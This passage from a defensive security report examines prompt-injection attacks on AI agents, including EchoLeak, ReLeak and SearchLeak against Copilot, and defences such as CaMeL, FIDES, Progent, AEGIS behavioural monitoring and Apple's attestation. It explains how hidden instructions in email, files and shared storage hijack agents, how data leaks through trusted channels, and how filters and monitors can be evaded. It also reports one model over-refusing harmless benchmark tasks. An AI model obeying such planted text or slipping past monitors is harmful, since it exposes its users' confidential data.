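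Copilot filtered both its input and its output, as ANSSI recommends in R25, but the two filters failed for different reasons. The input classifier had to judge language, and Ravia points out that hostile instructions can come in a vast range of topics, tones and languages, while good real-world examples for training a classifier are scarce. Filtering the output was easier because web addresses follow fixed rules, but the programmers had not covered every case. Software that permits only plain text could close that gap completely.

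A classifier that catches 99 of every 100 hostile emails would work well against junk mail, but an attacker who writes a few hundred versions of an email can expect some to get through, and needs only one. The attacker can also buy a Copilot subscription and test the versions there first. If Microsoft makes the classifier stricter, it will block more genuine mail, because customers and colleagues often ask each other to find and send things.

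Published defences against prompt injection have repeatedly failed once attackers adapted to them. Reddy and Gujral conclude that Copilot's classifier, link filter and content security policy each failed "under modest adversarial pressure".

The filters' contribution seems more than modest. Gruss told Goldman that the team spent about three months working out how Copilot operated. A crude hostile email would have triggered the classifier. Earlier versions of the attack worked only if the victim clicked a link or accepted an invitation to an unfamiliar site, so the researchers had to keep looking for a path that required neither. Each layer therefore made the attack harder, and a less patient attacker might have given up.

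But the attacker has to do most of that work only once. CISA classed the attack as automatable, so someone who had found a working version could have sent it to thousands of organisations. Filters are worth having against the many people who will try something they read online, but they are a poor main defence for files that a foreign intelligence service would spend three months trying to obtain.

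Aim's advice deserves some caution because the company recommended a real-time guardrail that it had developed itself, which adds another check to a product whose existing checks had just failed. Gruss went further, telling Goldman that the long-term remedy was to redesign agents, because they handle trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process".

### BSI's guidance on evasion attacks

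Germany's BSI warned of the underlying problem two years before EchoLeak became public. The full title of its *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2023) describes such attacks as an "intrinsic vulnerability" of language models built into applications. The attacks are "indirect" because the hostile text arrives in material the model retrieves.

In November 2025 BSI followed this with *Evasion Attacks on LLMs – Countermeasures in Practice*, the guide in which it concedes that no single measure fully solves the problem. In its report on the guide, The Decoder mentions two other cases like EchoLeak: Google's Gemini leaked data after processing a manipulated calendar entry, and hidden instructions in an email compromised ChatGPT's Deep Research function.

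BSI compiled the guide from public sources, according to *Evasion Attacks on LLMs* (2026), a notice from Deutscher Präventionstag, a German crime-prevention congress. The guide organises known countermeasures and combines them with design patterns for the system around the model. It therefore offers practical advice, not new experimental evidence that the countermeasures work.

As a starting point, BSI suggests three measures, which ayedo's *BSI*, a summary on a technology vendor's blog, lists as minimal privileges for the model's actions, labels on data and actions, and structured prompts. They would have helped to very different degrees against EchoLeak:

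- Minimal privileges would have stopped the leak if the organisation had counted contact with outside servers as a privilege. Taking away the right to send mail would have changed nothing.
- Labels would have helped if the search software had used them to keep outside mail away from internal files. A label that only the model reads is a request to the model.
- Structured prompts, which set instructions apart from other text, rely on the model to respect the structure.

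Beyond this baseline, the choice of measures depends on how the system is used, the available resources and the risk the organisation accepts. A defence ministry would sensibly start with the controls in the table's middle column, then add filters.

### The same boundaries in 2026

On 3 December 2026, Aim's former research team, now part of the security company Cato Networks, disclosed three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak. Each starts with an email from outside, which Copilot retrieves while answering an ordinary request. The data then leaves through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code. Microsoft closed these routes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026).

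*Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) refers to a "campaign" to steal data from victims, but researchers were again behind it, and Cato knows of no real attack.

The two main boundaries that failed in EchoLeak failed again. Outside mail still entered the same context as confidential data, and Copilot's output could still reach an attacker's server. The 2025 repair had evidently closed one path between the two without separating them. In *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, Faisal (2026) quotes the researchers' conclusion that "too little progress has been made". Cato sells AI security products and has an interest in saying so, but three new attack routes in the same product are decent evidence for it.

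Controls outside the model can also fail. Microsoft's documentation described a sandbox that blocked outgoing traffic, but AIAIAI.FYI notes that the block did not hold. An engineer can, however, test a network block by attempting a connection, then repair it and test it again, without having to predict how the model will react to new wording. The documentation alone did not give customers high assurance that the block worked.

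Keeping outside mail away from Copilot would not have been enough either. In June 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, an attack on Copilot's search function that began when an employee clicked a specially made link to a genuine Microsoft address. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* describes how the attack could expose emails, calendar entries and files. The hostile instructions arrived by a different route, but as in EchoLeak, the data left through a Microsoft service that Copilot trusted, in this case the Bing search engine. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and recorded no exploitation in its *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026).

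## CaMeL: keeping untrusted text away from decisions

EchoLeak worked because the model that read a stranger's email also decided what went into the answer. CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", gives those two jobs to different models. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced the design in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Unlike Hardy's capabilities, CaMeL's are tags on data that record where the data came from and who may read it.

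### Two models and an interpreter

CaMeL builds on a pattern that Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model can call tools but sees only the user's request. A quarantined model reads emails, files and web pages but has no tools. The privileged model can pass along the quarantined model's results by name, such as "email summary 1", without seeing the text. The CaMeL team found a flaw in this pattern, which Willison accepts in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). An attacker who cannot choose the tools can still corrupt what the quarantined model extracts, such as the address a document is sent to.

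CaMeL closes much of this gap with an interpreter, a piece of conventional software that runs a program one instruction at a time:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools, then writes a program in a restricted form of Python. It has seen no emails or files at this point.
2. The interpreter runs the program, calls the tools and stores each result as a named value.
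3. When the program needs a fact from free text, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model, which has to answer in a set format, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and permitted readers. Anything the program computes from a value inherits its labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with the policy for that tool. It then makes the call, refuses it or asks the user.

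In zero trust terms, the interpreter is the policy enforcement point. The labels show whether a request depends on a stranger's email, the attribute that was missing when Alice's assistant forwarded her contract.

### The labelling rule

CaMeL's labels come from information-flow control, an older branch of computer security. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, state the general rule. Let S(x) be the set of people who may have contributed to a value x, and R(x) the set of people who may read it. If a program computes z from x and y, then:

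- S(z) = S(x) ∪ S(y), so everyone who could have influenced either ingredient could have influenced the result.
- R(z) = R(x) ∩ R(y), so only people who may read both ingredients may read the result.
- The program may send z to a group T only if T ⊆ R(z), meaning that every recipient is a permitted reader.

The rule is deliberately cautious. A single untrusted sentence makes a whole summary untrusted, even if the summary does not use it.

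Suppose Alice asks her assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and tells it that the notes contain his address and the document's name. The CaMeL team used this request to demonstrate the flaw in the two-model pattern. Suppose also that Alice, Bob and a contractor called Carl can all read and edit the notes, and that the document is a budget that Alice wrote and only she and Bob may read.

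| Value | How the program gets it | Possible contributors | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| notes | Opens the meeting notes | Alice, Bob, Carl | Alice, Bob, Carl |
| document_name | The quarantined model extracts it from notes | Alice, Bob, Carl | Alice, Bob, Carl |
| address | The quarantined model extracts it from notes | Alice, Bob, Carl | Alice, Bob, Carl |
| document | Opens the file called document_name | Alice, Bob, Carl | Alice, Bob |

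Carl counts as a possible contributor to the document, although he never touched the budget, because he could have changed the name the program used to find it.

Suppose Carl has hidden a line in the notes that gives his own address as Bob's. The quarantined model extracts Carl's address, and the program calls the mail tool with it. The interpreter refuses the call because Carl is not a permitted reader of the document. If the notes are accurate, the address is Bob's and the email goes out. A stricter policy would also require a check of who could have influenced the address. Because Carl could have, it would require Alice to confirm the recipient even when the notes are accurate.

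Carl could instead change the document's name, so that Bob receives a salary list he is allowed to read but did not request. The rule about readers does not stop this because Bob has permission to read the list. The rule protects confidentiality, but Carl can still manipulate which document is sent.

### What CaMeL guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) defines CaMeL's central guarantee as control-flow integrity. Control flow is the selection and order of tool calls. An agent has control-flow integrity if only trusted information, such as the user's request and the tool descriptions, determines its plan, and the agent never leaves that plan. Text the agent reads later can influence which of the plan's branches it takes but cannot add a branch. If the organisation has written policies, the interpreter also enforces them on every tool call.

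When Alice asks for a summary of her morning mail, the program reads the messages and summarises them. It contains no instruction to search her files or send anything, and the stranger's message cannot add one, however persuasive it is. Unlike a filter, this protection works even if no software recognises the message as hostile.

The guarantee depends on the user's request being trustworthy. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, object that an attacker could trick an employee into giving the assistant a harmful request. They propose screening requests for suspicious links and phrases, which brings back a filter that attackers can try to evade. The organisation also has to label incoming data correctly and write policies that forbid harmful data flows, because the interpreter enforces the labels and policies even when they are wrong.

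CaMeL's security also depends on the interpreter tracking labels without gaps. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies several gaps, including one involving code that does not run. For example, a program might set a public variable, "rich", to true, then change it to false if a secret bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the change never happens, so CaMeL never marks "rich" as secret. A later instruction to send an email if "rich" is true then reveals that the balance is high. An outsider cannot write this program, but the privileged model might produce something similar by accident.

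CaMeL can also retry after a failed run, but its label tracking doesn't cover the software that restarts it. Whether a policy blocked the previous attempt can reveal one bit about a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal more. CaMeL censors error messages to limit this leak, but offers no formal guarantee.

The CaMeL team offered no proof that the interpreter is sound and called formalisation a "crucial direction" for further work. Garby and colleagues supply such a proof for LLMbda, their own small programming language for agents. They proved that secret or untrusted inputs cannot affect results labelled as public or trusted, except by determining whether the program finishes. Programs can override a label only through an explicit instruction that a reviewer can find. A computer checked the proofs in the proof language Lean. The proofs are high-assurance evidence about the interpreter,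 but an organisation would still need to establish that its server runs an unaltered copy.

### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers commonly test these defences on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 realistic tasks and, in its original version, 629 security test cases. The tasks cover office work (40), team chat (21), travel booking (20) and banking (16). Each security case combines an ordinary task with an attacker's goal that is hidden in something a tool returns. For instance, the user asks the agent to read two people's websites and send them feedback, but one site contains an instruction to send a suspicious link to a colleague.

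Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL originally completed 67% of the tasks. The figure is second-hand, and the paper they cite for it is about a different subject. Newer tests give a better idea of CaMeL's drawbacks.

Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL three times on each of the 16 banking tasks with each of two models. With policies off, it completed 32 of 48 attempts using GPT-5.2 and 34 using MiMo-v2.5. With policies on, it completed 18 with each model. Five attacks succeeded in 622 completed runs without policies, and none succeeded in 588 with them. These counts exclude some planned attack runs that did not finish.

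Separating the two models therefore stopped nearly all the attacks before any policy applied. In about two thirds of the banking cases, the attacker needed a tool call that would not normally appear in a program written for the user's task. The policies stopped the rest of the attacks, but also cut the number of completed tasks by almost half.

Some of those lost tasks were unsafe. Several ask the agent to read a file and make a payment according to its contents, so someone who can edit the file could control the payment. TypeGuard, a system with comparable policies, showed a similar drop on the team-chat tasks, from 15 of 21 completed to 8. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. A security officer might reasonably consider some of these refusals correct, but employees would still have to make the payments themselves.

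Randori, an agent that Garby and colleagues wrote in LLMbda, completed 36 of 48 attempts with GPT-5.2 while enforcing its policies. It tests its program on artificial data before running it on the real accounts. The privileged model may also "endorse" selected untrusted values for use in sensitive calls, but it must decide to do so before it sees any outside text. Without endorsement, Randori's score with another model, Qwen3.7-plus, fell from 36 to 30. Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, which gives it some advantage in the comparison. Two of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both by replacing the contents of a file that specified whom the agent should pay.

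CaMeL also takes more time and money than a single model. Tallam and Miller estimate that the second model roughly doubles the number of model calls, and that checking ten emails could take more than ten seconds. They based this on published GPT-4 response times and did not measure CaMeL. The CaMeL team suggests using a smaller model for the quarantined work, since extracting an address is easier than planning. An organisation could run that model on its own machines, which would keep the contents of its files from the company providing the privileged model.

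### Teams of agents

Organisations increasingly divide work among several agents, with one assigning tasks to the rest. Peters-Gill and colleagues, including CaMeL co-author Ilia Shumailov, found that protecting each agent with CaMeL does not protect the group as a whole.

In their demonstration, a user asks the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants' details on Slack. A database agent fetches the details, and the coordinating agent correctly treats them as untrusted. It then puts the summary, which includes a hostile line from the database, into a written instruction for a notification agent. That agent's privileged model treats the whole instruction as its user's request and writes a program that also emails the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers call this "boundary laundering", because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another.

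The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. An instruction might be "send the recipient the provided content", while the actual recipient and content travel as labelled values that the receiving agent's privileged model cannot see. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested both versions on MultiAgentDojo, which divides AgentDojo's tools among several agents. The completion percentages in the table come from runs without attacks, and the attack percentages come from 949 cases for each model and set-up.

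| Model | Tasks completed: no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded: no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1 | 84.4 | 84.4 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4 | 38.1 | 24.7 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3 | 42.3 | 26.8 | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8 | 13.4 | 7.2 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

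Fable 5 refused many harmless tasks, perhaps because it recognised the benchmark as a security test, so its completion figures cover only 45 tasks. With the refusals included, it scores 69.1% without CaMeL and 52.6% with multi-CaMeL.

Stronger models' scores generally drop less, probably because these models are better at writing a complete program in advance. The pattern isn't reliable, though. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, multi-CaMeL lowered Fable 5's score by about 20 percentage points and GPT-5.5's by only eight. All these runs used CaMeL without policies, since any choice of policies would have been arbitrary. An organisation that adds policies should expect more tasks to fail.

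GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the benchmark without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that better models will make such designs unnecessary, because the benchmark's attacks do not adapt to the defence. They point to a large public competition in which attackers succeeded against every frontier model tested. CaMeL's main advantage with the newest models is therefore its guarantee, which a benchmark with weak attacks hardly measures.

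### Limits and the CaMeL team's replies

The CaMeL team does not consider prompt injection solved. Willison quotes them as saying that users have to "codify and specify security policies and maintain them". Tallam and Miller expect large organisations with hundreds of connected tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. They recommend keeping the rules in one place, in a language designed for access policies, where staff can test and audit them.

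The team also acknowledges that users tire of approving requests, as Nadia might by her fortieth draft. Willison mentions the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. Tallam and Miller would ask for approval less often. Reading ordinary data would require none, changes within the user's own files would require a quick confirmation if untrusted data were involved, and irreversible or externally visible actions would require strong approval. This resembles ANSSI's R9 but adds a rough test for which actions are critical.

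False text can still make an answer wrong. If Alice asks for a summary of three emails, an instruction in one of them can cause the quarantined model to return an empty summary or a wrong figure. The tool calls don't change, so control-flow integrity holds even though Alice reads something untrue. Garby and colleagues report that two attacks succeeded in the CaMeL team's own evaluation. One was a payment dictated by a document, which the team places outside the threats CaMeL addresses. The other counted as a success only because the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word and the benchmark searched for that text. The team's position on the payment is consistent, since labels record where a bill came from but can't show whether it is genuine, which accountants still have to determine.

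Some ordinary requests cannot be fully planned in advance. For example, nobody can know which tools "Do everything on my to-do list that is due today" requires without reading the list. Peters-Gill and colleagues attribute most of the failed tasks in their tests to committing to a plan this early. In other cases, an agent could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby ones, and the program continued with the wrong figures.

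A privileged model can get around the restriction by writing a very general program. For a banking task that required the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely, CaMeL sometimes wrote a loop that read each instruction and called whichever tool it named. The agent still followed its plan, but the plan let the file's author choose the tools, so only the policies could stop a harmful call. An organisation that relies on control-flow integrity alone would need to check for programs like this.

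### FIDES, Progent and other authorisation designs

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, lets the agent plan step by step. Its planning model sees trusted results directly, while the software hides untrusted ones in named variables. The model may open a variable, but the conversation then counts as untrusted and policies block consequential tools. It can also have a separate model answer a yes-or-no question about an email, such as whether it requests a meeting, and a policy may allow that small amount of outside influence. This design suits tasks whose next step depends on what the agent reads. In AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with policies, after the researchers removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged. With policies, FIDES completed 52.5% of the banking tasks and the ordinary agent completed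 37.5%. Without policies, the ordinary agent completed 98.8%. FIDES restricts direct flows of data, but an observer may still infer something from which tools the agent calls. Garby and colleagues add that its exceptions for small answers are hard to audit, because an intended release and a leak can look the same.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) restricts an agent's tool calls but does not track where data came from. Its rules allow or forbid a call according to the tool's name and arguments, for example permitting Slack messages only to Alice. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then checks whether each change would permit anything new. Changes that only narrow the permissions take effect automatically, but any expansion needs approval. On AgentDojo,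 Progent reduced successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% even with every expansion approved, and human review reduced them to zero. Only 6% of changes were expansions. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises handwritten rules as error-prone and warns that hostile text could loosen them during an update. The solver catches such loosening, but someone must then refuse it. It may not help with Carl's trick, because if the first rules allow email to any address, restricting them to the false address in the notes counts as a narrowing. In practice, Progent has the advantage of fitting between an existing agent and its tools, whereas CaMeL requires a different kind of agent.

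*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, September 2026) reviews 89 sources and compares a wider range of mechanisms against seven requirements, including permissions based on roles or attributes, capabilities, and systems for managing agents' identities. The survey proposes deciding authorisation at each tool call, based on who delegated authority to whom and where the content behind the request came from. Progent mainly addresses delegated authority, while CaMeL and FIDES track the content, so an organisation could sensibly combine them. The survey also follows one refused call from the user's instruction to the audit record and shows how the outcome depends on where the enforcement point sits. It identifies two main unresolved gaps, enforcement during operation and "aggregation bounds", which limit what many separate actions may add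 up to.

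## Attestation: checking agents on a shared supercomputer

An organisation that relies on the LLMbda proofs can use remote attestation to check that its server runs an unaltered copy of the program. The server's hardware signs a statement of which software is running, and someone elsewhere checks the statement before trusting the server with data. A research team has tried to extend this method to check an agent's behaviour as well as its software, on the kind of supercomputer that many research groups share.

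### How remote attestation works

Suppose a ministry wants to send confidential files to a language model on a server in another organisation's data centre.

1. The ministry's specialists examine a software release and put its hash on a list of approved values. A hash is a short number computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different one.
2. As the server starts, its hardware and firmware compute the hashes of the software they load. These hashes are called measurements.
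3. The ministry's verifier, a program on a separate machine, sends the server a fresh random number.
4. The server's hardware puts the measurements and the random number into a report and signs it with a key protected by the chip.
5. The verifier checks the signature, the random number and the measurements. The random number stops a compromised server from reusing a report from last month, when its software was still intact.
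6. If everything matches, the ministry releases the key that opens the files.

The verifier accepts the server only if the measurement is on the list of approved values and a valid signature covers both the measurement and the random number the verifier has just sent.

The attestation report also describes the hardware, including the processor model, the firmware version and a unique identifier from the manufacturer, according to ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025). The ministry could therefore also refuse a server with outdated firmware. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* recommends checking a machine before giving it access to protected resources.

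Attestation is a central part of confidential computing, in which hardware isolates a running program and encrypts its memory to keep the machine's owner from reading the data. The program's code is not secret at first, because the processor needs it unencrypted to start. ANSSI explains that an organisation can start with a small unencrypted program that fetches the rest from encrypted storage. The small program has to check what it fetches, or the attestation measurement covers little more than the small program itself. In 2025 researchers published physical attacks on confidential-computing hardware, and Intel and AMD replied that their products were not designed to prevent such attacks.

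A measurement covers only what someone has chosen to hash. If that includes the model file, the developer's instructions and the list of connected tools, a matching report shows that these are the approved versions, but not that the model's next decision will be sound. EchoLeak worked against Microsoft's genuine software, so a correct attestation report would still have matched while the attack was leaking data.

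### Why supercomputing centres are exposed

A supercomputer consists of many machines, called nodes, with shared storage. A scheduling program, often Slurm, assigns researchers' jobs to the nodes. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) considers a job that is an AI agent running with its user's login credentials and file permissions. An agent started for one project can therefore often read the user's other projects.

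Li and colleagues, who work at Texas Tech University and NVIDIA, consider the "hijacked authorized agent" the most dangerous threat to such centres. The attacker needs no stolen password and no extra rights, only a way to put text in front of the agent. They describe four kinds of attack:

- An attacker hides instructions in shared storage, for instance in the header of an astronomical image, and the agent reads them as scientific data.
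- Slurm places the attacker's job on the same node as the agent, and the job leaves instructions in the folder for temporary files.
- A compromised tool returns instructions along with its results.
- One hijacked agent copies data to a shared folder, and another user's hijacked agent picks it up and sends it out. Each agent looks harmless on its own.

Getting data out is also fairly easy. The agent constantly sends encrypted text to the company that runs its model, over a connection the centre has approved. A hijacked agent can put stolen data into that text, where network monitoring cannot read it. Li and colleagues assume that the model provider's systems are secure, and they do not explain how the attacker would then collect the data from the provider. The agent could perhaps log in to the provider with the attacker's account.

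In the threat model, the attacker can write to shared folders, run jobs next to the agent, observe the timing and volume of its traffic, and keep control of the agent from one session to the next. The attacker does not have administrator rights and has not compromised the scheduler or the verifier.

### Measuring behaviour

Li and colleagues' prototype, AEGIS, compares an agent's actions with the task its user gave it. They call this "behavioral attestation". For an agent that analyses genomes, it would work as follows:

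1. The centre gives the agent a profile of permitted behaviour. This covers the files it may read or change, the servers it may contact, how much data it may send, the programs it may start, its running time, and whether it may exchange data with other agents.
2. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the job's number in Slurm, so that an attacker cannot substitute a more permissive one.
3. A collector on the node records six kinds of request to the operating system, including opening a file, connecting to a server and starting a program.
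4. Every second, the collector sends a signed bundle of evidence to a central verifier. It contains the files accessed, the amounts of data and a hash of the state of the agent's process. The verifier also sends random challenges, which make it harder to delay a report.
5. The verifier compares the evidence with the profile and with the activity of other agents. If one agent writes to a file and another soon reads it, the verifier can report a hidden channel between them.
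6. Slurm carries out the response. Depending on the severity, it slows the job, cuts off its access to shared storage, suspends it, or ends it and revokes its credentials.

The verifier resembles a policy decision point, except that it evaluates actions the agent has already taken. The profile does not remove any of the user's permissions, so if the genome agent tries to open a file from another project, the operating system allows it, and AEGIS reports the violation at the end of that second. CaMeL's interpreter, in contrast, blocks a forbidden tool call before it runs.

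AEGIS also lacks the hardware signature that makes ordinary attestation hard to forge. Its evidence comes from a software collector, and Li and colleagues assume the collector and the core of the operating system are trustworthy. An attacker who gained administrator rights on the node could send the verifier false evidence. A centre could reduce this risk by having hardware attest the operating system and the collector when the node starts, though Li and colleagues do not describe this step.

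Users can write a profile themselves, start from a template, or have a language model derive one from the task description. Li and colleagues want a person to review the profile where an organisation needs high assurance. Review matters because a model could easily allow access to an entire project folder when the task needs only three files, and AEGIS would then enforce the overly broad profile.

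### Detection, delay and false alarms

Li and colleagues ran the working system on a single 256-core machine. They tried each of the four attacks three times, and AEGIS detected all twelve attempts.

| Attack | What revealed it | Median delay (milliseconds) | Median data sent before detection (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in shared storage | A forbidden file and an unapproved server | 500.27 | 68 |
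| Instructions from a neighbouring job | A breach of the network rules | 500.13 | 50 |
| Compromised tool | A sensitive file and a breach of the rules on sending data | 500.19 | 519 |
| Cooperating agents | A forbidden file and the hidden channel | 500.19 | 503 |

The delays are almost identical because the researchers launched each attack halfway through a one-second reporting interval. The delay depends mainly on that interval, falling to about 50 milliseconds with reports every 100 milliseconds and rising to five seconds with reports every ten seconds. It would be almost the full interval for an attack that began just after a report. These figures exclude the time Slurm needs to stop the job.

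The amounts of data are small because the attacks used small messages. Over an ordinary one-gigabit connection, an agent could send about 60 megabytes in half a second, and even 68 bytes are enough for a password. AEGIS is therefore much better at protecting a huge collection of genomes, which takes hours to copy, than at protecting a login key.

Checking the evidence used about 0.04% of the processor's capacity at the one-second setting. Recording the agent's requests added 24% to the running time in tests that only opened files and 28% in tests that only read them. Li and colleagues treat these as worst cases. In a simulated workload with ten agents, the total overhead was 0.33% for jobs that mostly calculate and 3.87% for jobs that mostly read and write. It was about 4% for a mixed workload with 500 agents, but nobody has measured this on a real cluster.

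Other comparisons also used prepared records of attacks. AEGIS detected all four attacks, while network monitoring, file auditing and strict sandboxing each detected two. Software that analysed each agent separately detected none. Li and colleagues built these competing defences themselves, so a centre with well-tuned commercial products might do better. The failure of the separate analysis is more informative, because software that examines only one agent can't detect a transfer between two, however well it is tuned.

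They also removed parts of AEGIS to see which ones mattered. AEGIS missed one attack when it lacked any one of four parts: the limits on data volume, the list of sensitive files, the comparison between agents, or the patterns of known attacks. With only the rules about file locations, it missed all four attacks. Without the attack patterns, which are off by default, it missed the simulated attack through a compromised tool. This is in tension with their argument that permitted behaviour is a better basis for defence than known attack patterns. An attacker can still reword the instructions to avoid a known pattern, as with the filters in Copilot.

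The prototype raised no false alarms in six simulated workflows with 42 harmless actions. The sample is so small that the true rate could be as high as about 7%, even if the actions had been randomly selected from ordinary work. The rate matters because a false alarm can suspend a calculation that has been running for a week. The rule about hidden channels looks most likely to cause false alarms, since colleagues on a supercomputer routinely read files that others have just written. Only one of the six workflows involved more than one agent, and its profile permitted the cooperation.

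### Inside the permitted boundary

Li and colleagues argue convincingly that a centre has to check what an agent does as well as who started it, because a hijacked agent's credentials remain valid. AEGIS also adds up actions over time and across agents, which partly addresses the "aggregation bounds" that Surapani and colleagues listed as unsolved.

The prototype catches a bad decision only when it leads to an action outside the profile. Suppose the genome agent follows hidden text telling it to drop every sample that contradicts a certain result. The agent reads permitted files, runs a permitted program and writes to its own results folder, so AEGIS detects no violation and the researcher publishes a false conclusion. Ordinary attestation of the model would not catch this either.

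AEGIS only partly covers leaks through the approved connection to the model provider. It does not read the encrypted text. It can limit how much the agent sends and report files the agent should not have opened, but a patient attacker could send the project's own data in small portions within the limit. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an action does not count as a violation if it falls in a gap in the profile. Their live tests did not include an attacker who knew the profile and tried to stay within it, which would have been much harder to catch than the four attacks they tested.

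### Separate certificates and hidden passwords in Agyn

AEGIS monitors an agent that holds all its user's credentials. A centre could also give the agent fewer credentials to misuse. *Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes an open-source platform that gives each running agent its own certificate, a digital identity document that other programs can check. The platform creates the certificate when the agent starts and deletes that identity when the agent stops, which by default happens after five minutes without activity. Other services can therefore tell which agent is making a request, and rules limit each agent to the services it needs.

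Agyn also keeps passwords out of the model's reach. The agent runs in one container, an isolated environment with its own files and processes, while each tool server runs in another. The platform puts a database password only in the container of the tool that uses it. When the agent needs a record, it asks the tool, which logs in to the database and returns the result. Even a completely hijacked model cannot reveal the password unless the tool returns it by mistake.

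A hijacked agent can still ask the tool for the wrong record, making the tool a confused deputy that misuses its own access even though its password is well protected. Benkovich and Valkov, who develop Agyn, compared the features of five platforms and concluded that only Agyn combines seven of them, including credential isolation and zero trust networking. They report no attack tests. Agyn also keeps an agent's working files between sessions, so hostile instructions saved there could remain when the agent restarts with a new certificate.

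### Private Cloud Compute: checking the operator

On the supercomputer, attestation lets the operator check its users' agents, whereas Apple uses it to let users check the operator. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests too demanding for the model on a phone or computer. The server has to read a request to answer it, so encryption can't hide the contents from the server as well.

*Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's 2024 description of the design, sets five requirements. The servers may use personal data only to answer the request and must not keep it. Technical means must enforce the guarantees. Administrators must not be able to bypass them, and an attacker must not be able to single out a particular user. Outside researchers must be able to verify all this.

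Before sending a request, the user's device examines the attestations of several servers and compares their measurements with a public log of Apple's software releases. It encrypts the request only for servers whose software appears in the log. Apple can add entries to the log but cannot remove one without detection. If Apple secretly ran a version that copied requests, users' devices would refuse to use it unless Apple had put its hash in the public log.

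Apple also left out the remote access that administrators normally use to repair a server. The servers have no general logging system, and they change the encryption keys for their stored data at every restart, making the old data unreadable. A relay run by another company hides the user's internet address. Apple's threat model includes an attacker with physical access to a server. Requests do not reveal which user sent them, so an attacker who broke into one machine could not pick out a particular person's data.

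Apple publishes each release for inspection within 90 days of its entry in the log, so devices may trust a release for weeks before any outsider has examined it. The log guarantees that a harmful release would leave evidence, but researchers might find that evidence only after the release had handled many requests.

### What outsiders have found

In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) independently studied the system by reverse-engineering the software on Apple devices. They confirmed that the devices use the published protocol, but found departures from it. A token meant for a single request worked between two and five times. The servers accepted tokens from a different computer, although Apple's documentation described a check that the tokens belonged together. The servers also skipped a signature check that appears in Apple's published source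 code.

These departures did not expose the contents of any request, and some mainly concern Apple's protection against overuse. But they show that published code can differ from what a service does. Researchers also cannot compile Apple's source code into an identical copy of the released software, so they have to examine the compiled program, which is much harder to read. Dittmar and colleagues reported their findings to Apple, which clarified its documentation but left the protocol and checks unchanged.

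Attested software can also contain ordinary mistakes. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026) records a flaw that might have let an attacker in a privileged network position obtain sensitive information from Private Cloud Compute. *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* (Amir, 2026) reports that Apple fixed the flaw and paid the outside researcher who found it $150,000. A server running the flawed release would have passed attestation, because it was running exactly the software Apple had approved. The episode still supports Apple's decision to let outsiders inspect its releases and pay them for what they find.

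In June 2026 Apple began extending Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, with Intel processors and NVIDIA chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* keeps the system's five requirements and adds a cryptographically verifiable, append-only record of all the Google hardware in use. For components that could leak user data if compromised, attestation relies on at least two independent manufacturers. Apple still approves all the software, so this arrangement would not give a government national control of the service. Apple planned to introduce the full protections gradually during the summer preview, and promised an updated security guide and access for researchers later in the year. In July it added a notice for features that send data to Google's servers (Christoffel, 2026, *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google*).

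Attestation does not cover everything that happens to a server before it goes into service, so Apple has also commissioned an outside examination of how it prepares the servers. The published report from Apple (2026) and the auditor Ernst & Young covers the controls in place from May 2025 to April 2026.

### An approved program that keeps a copy

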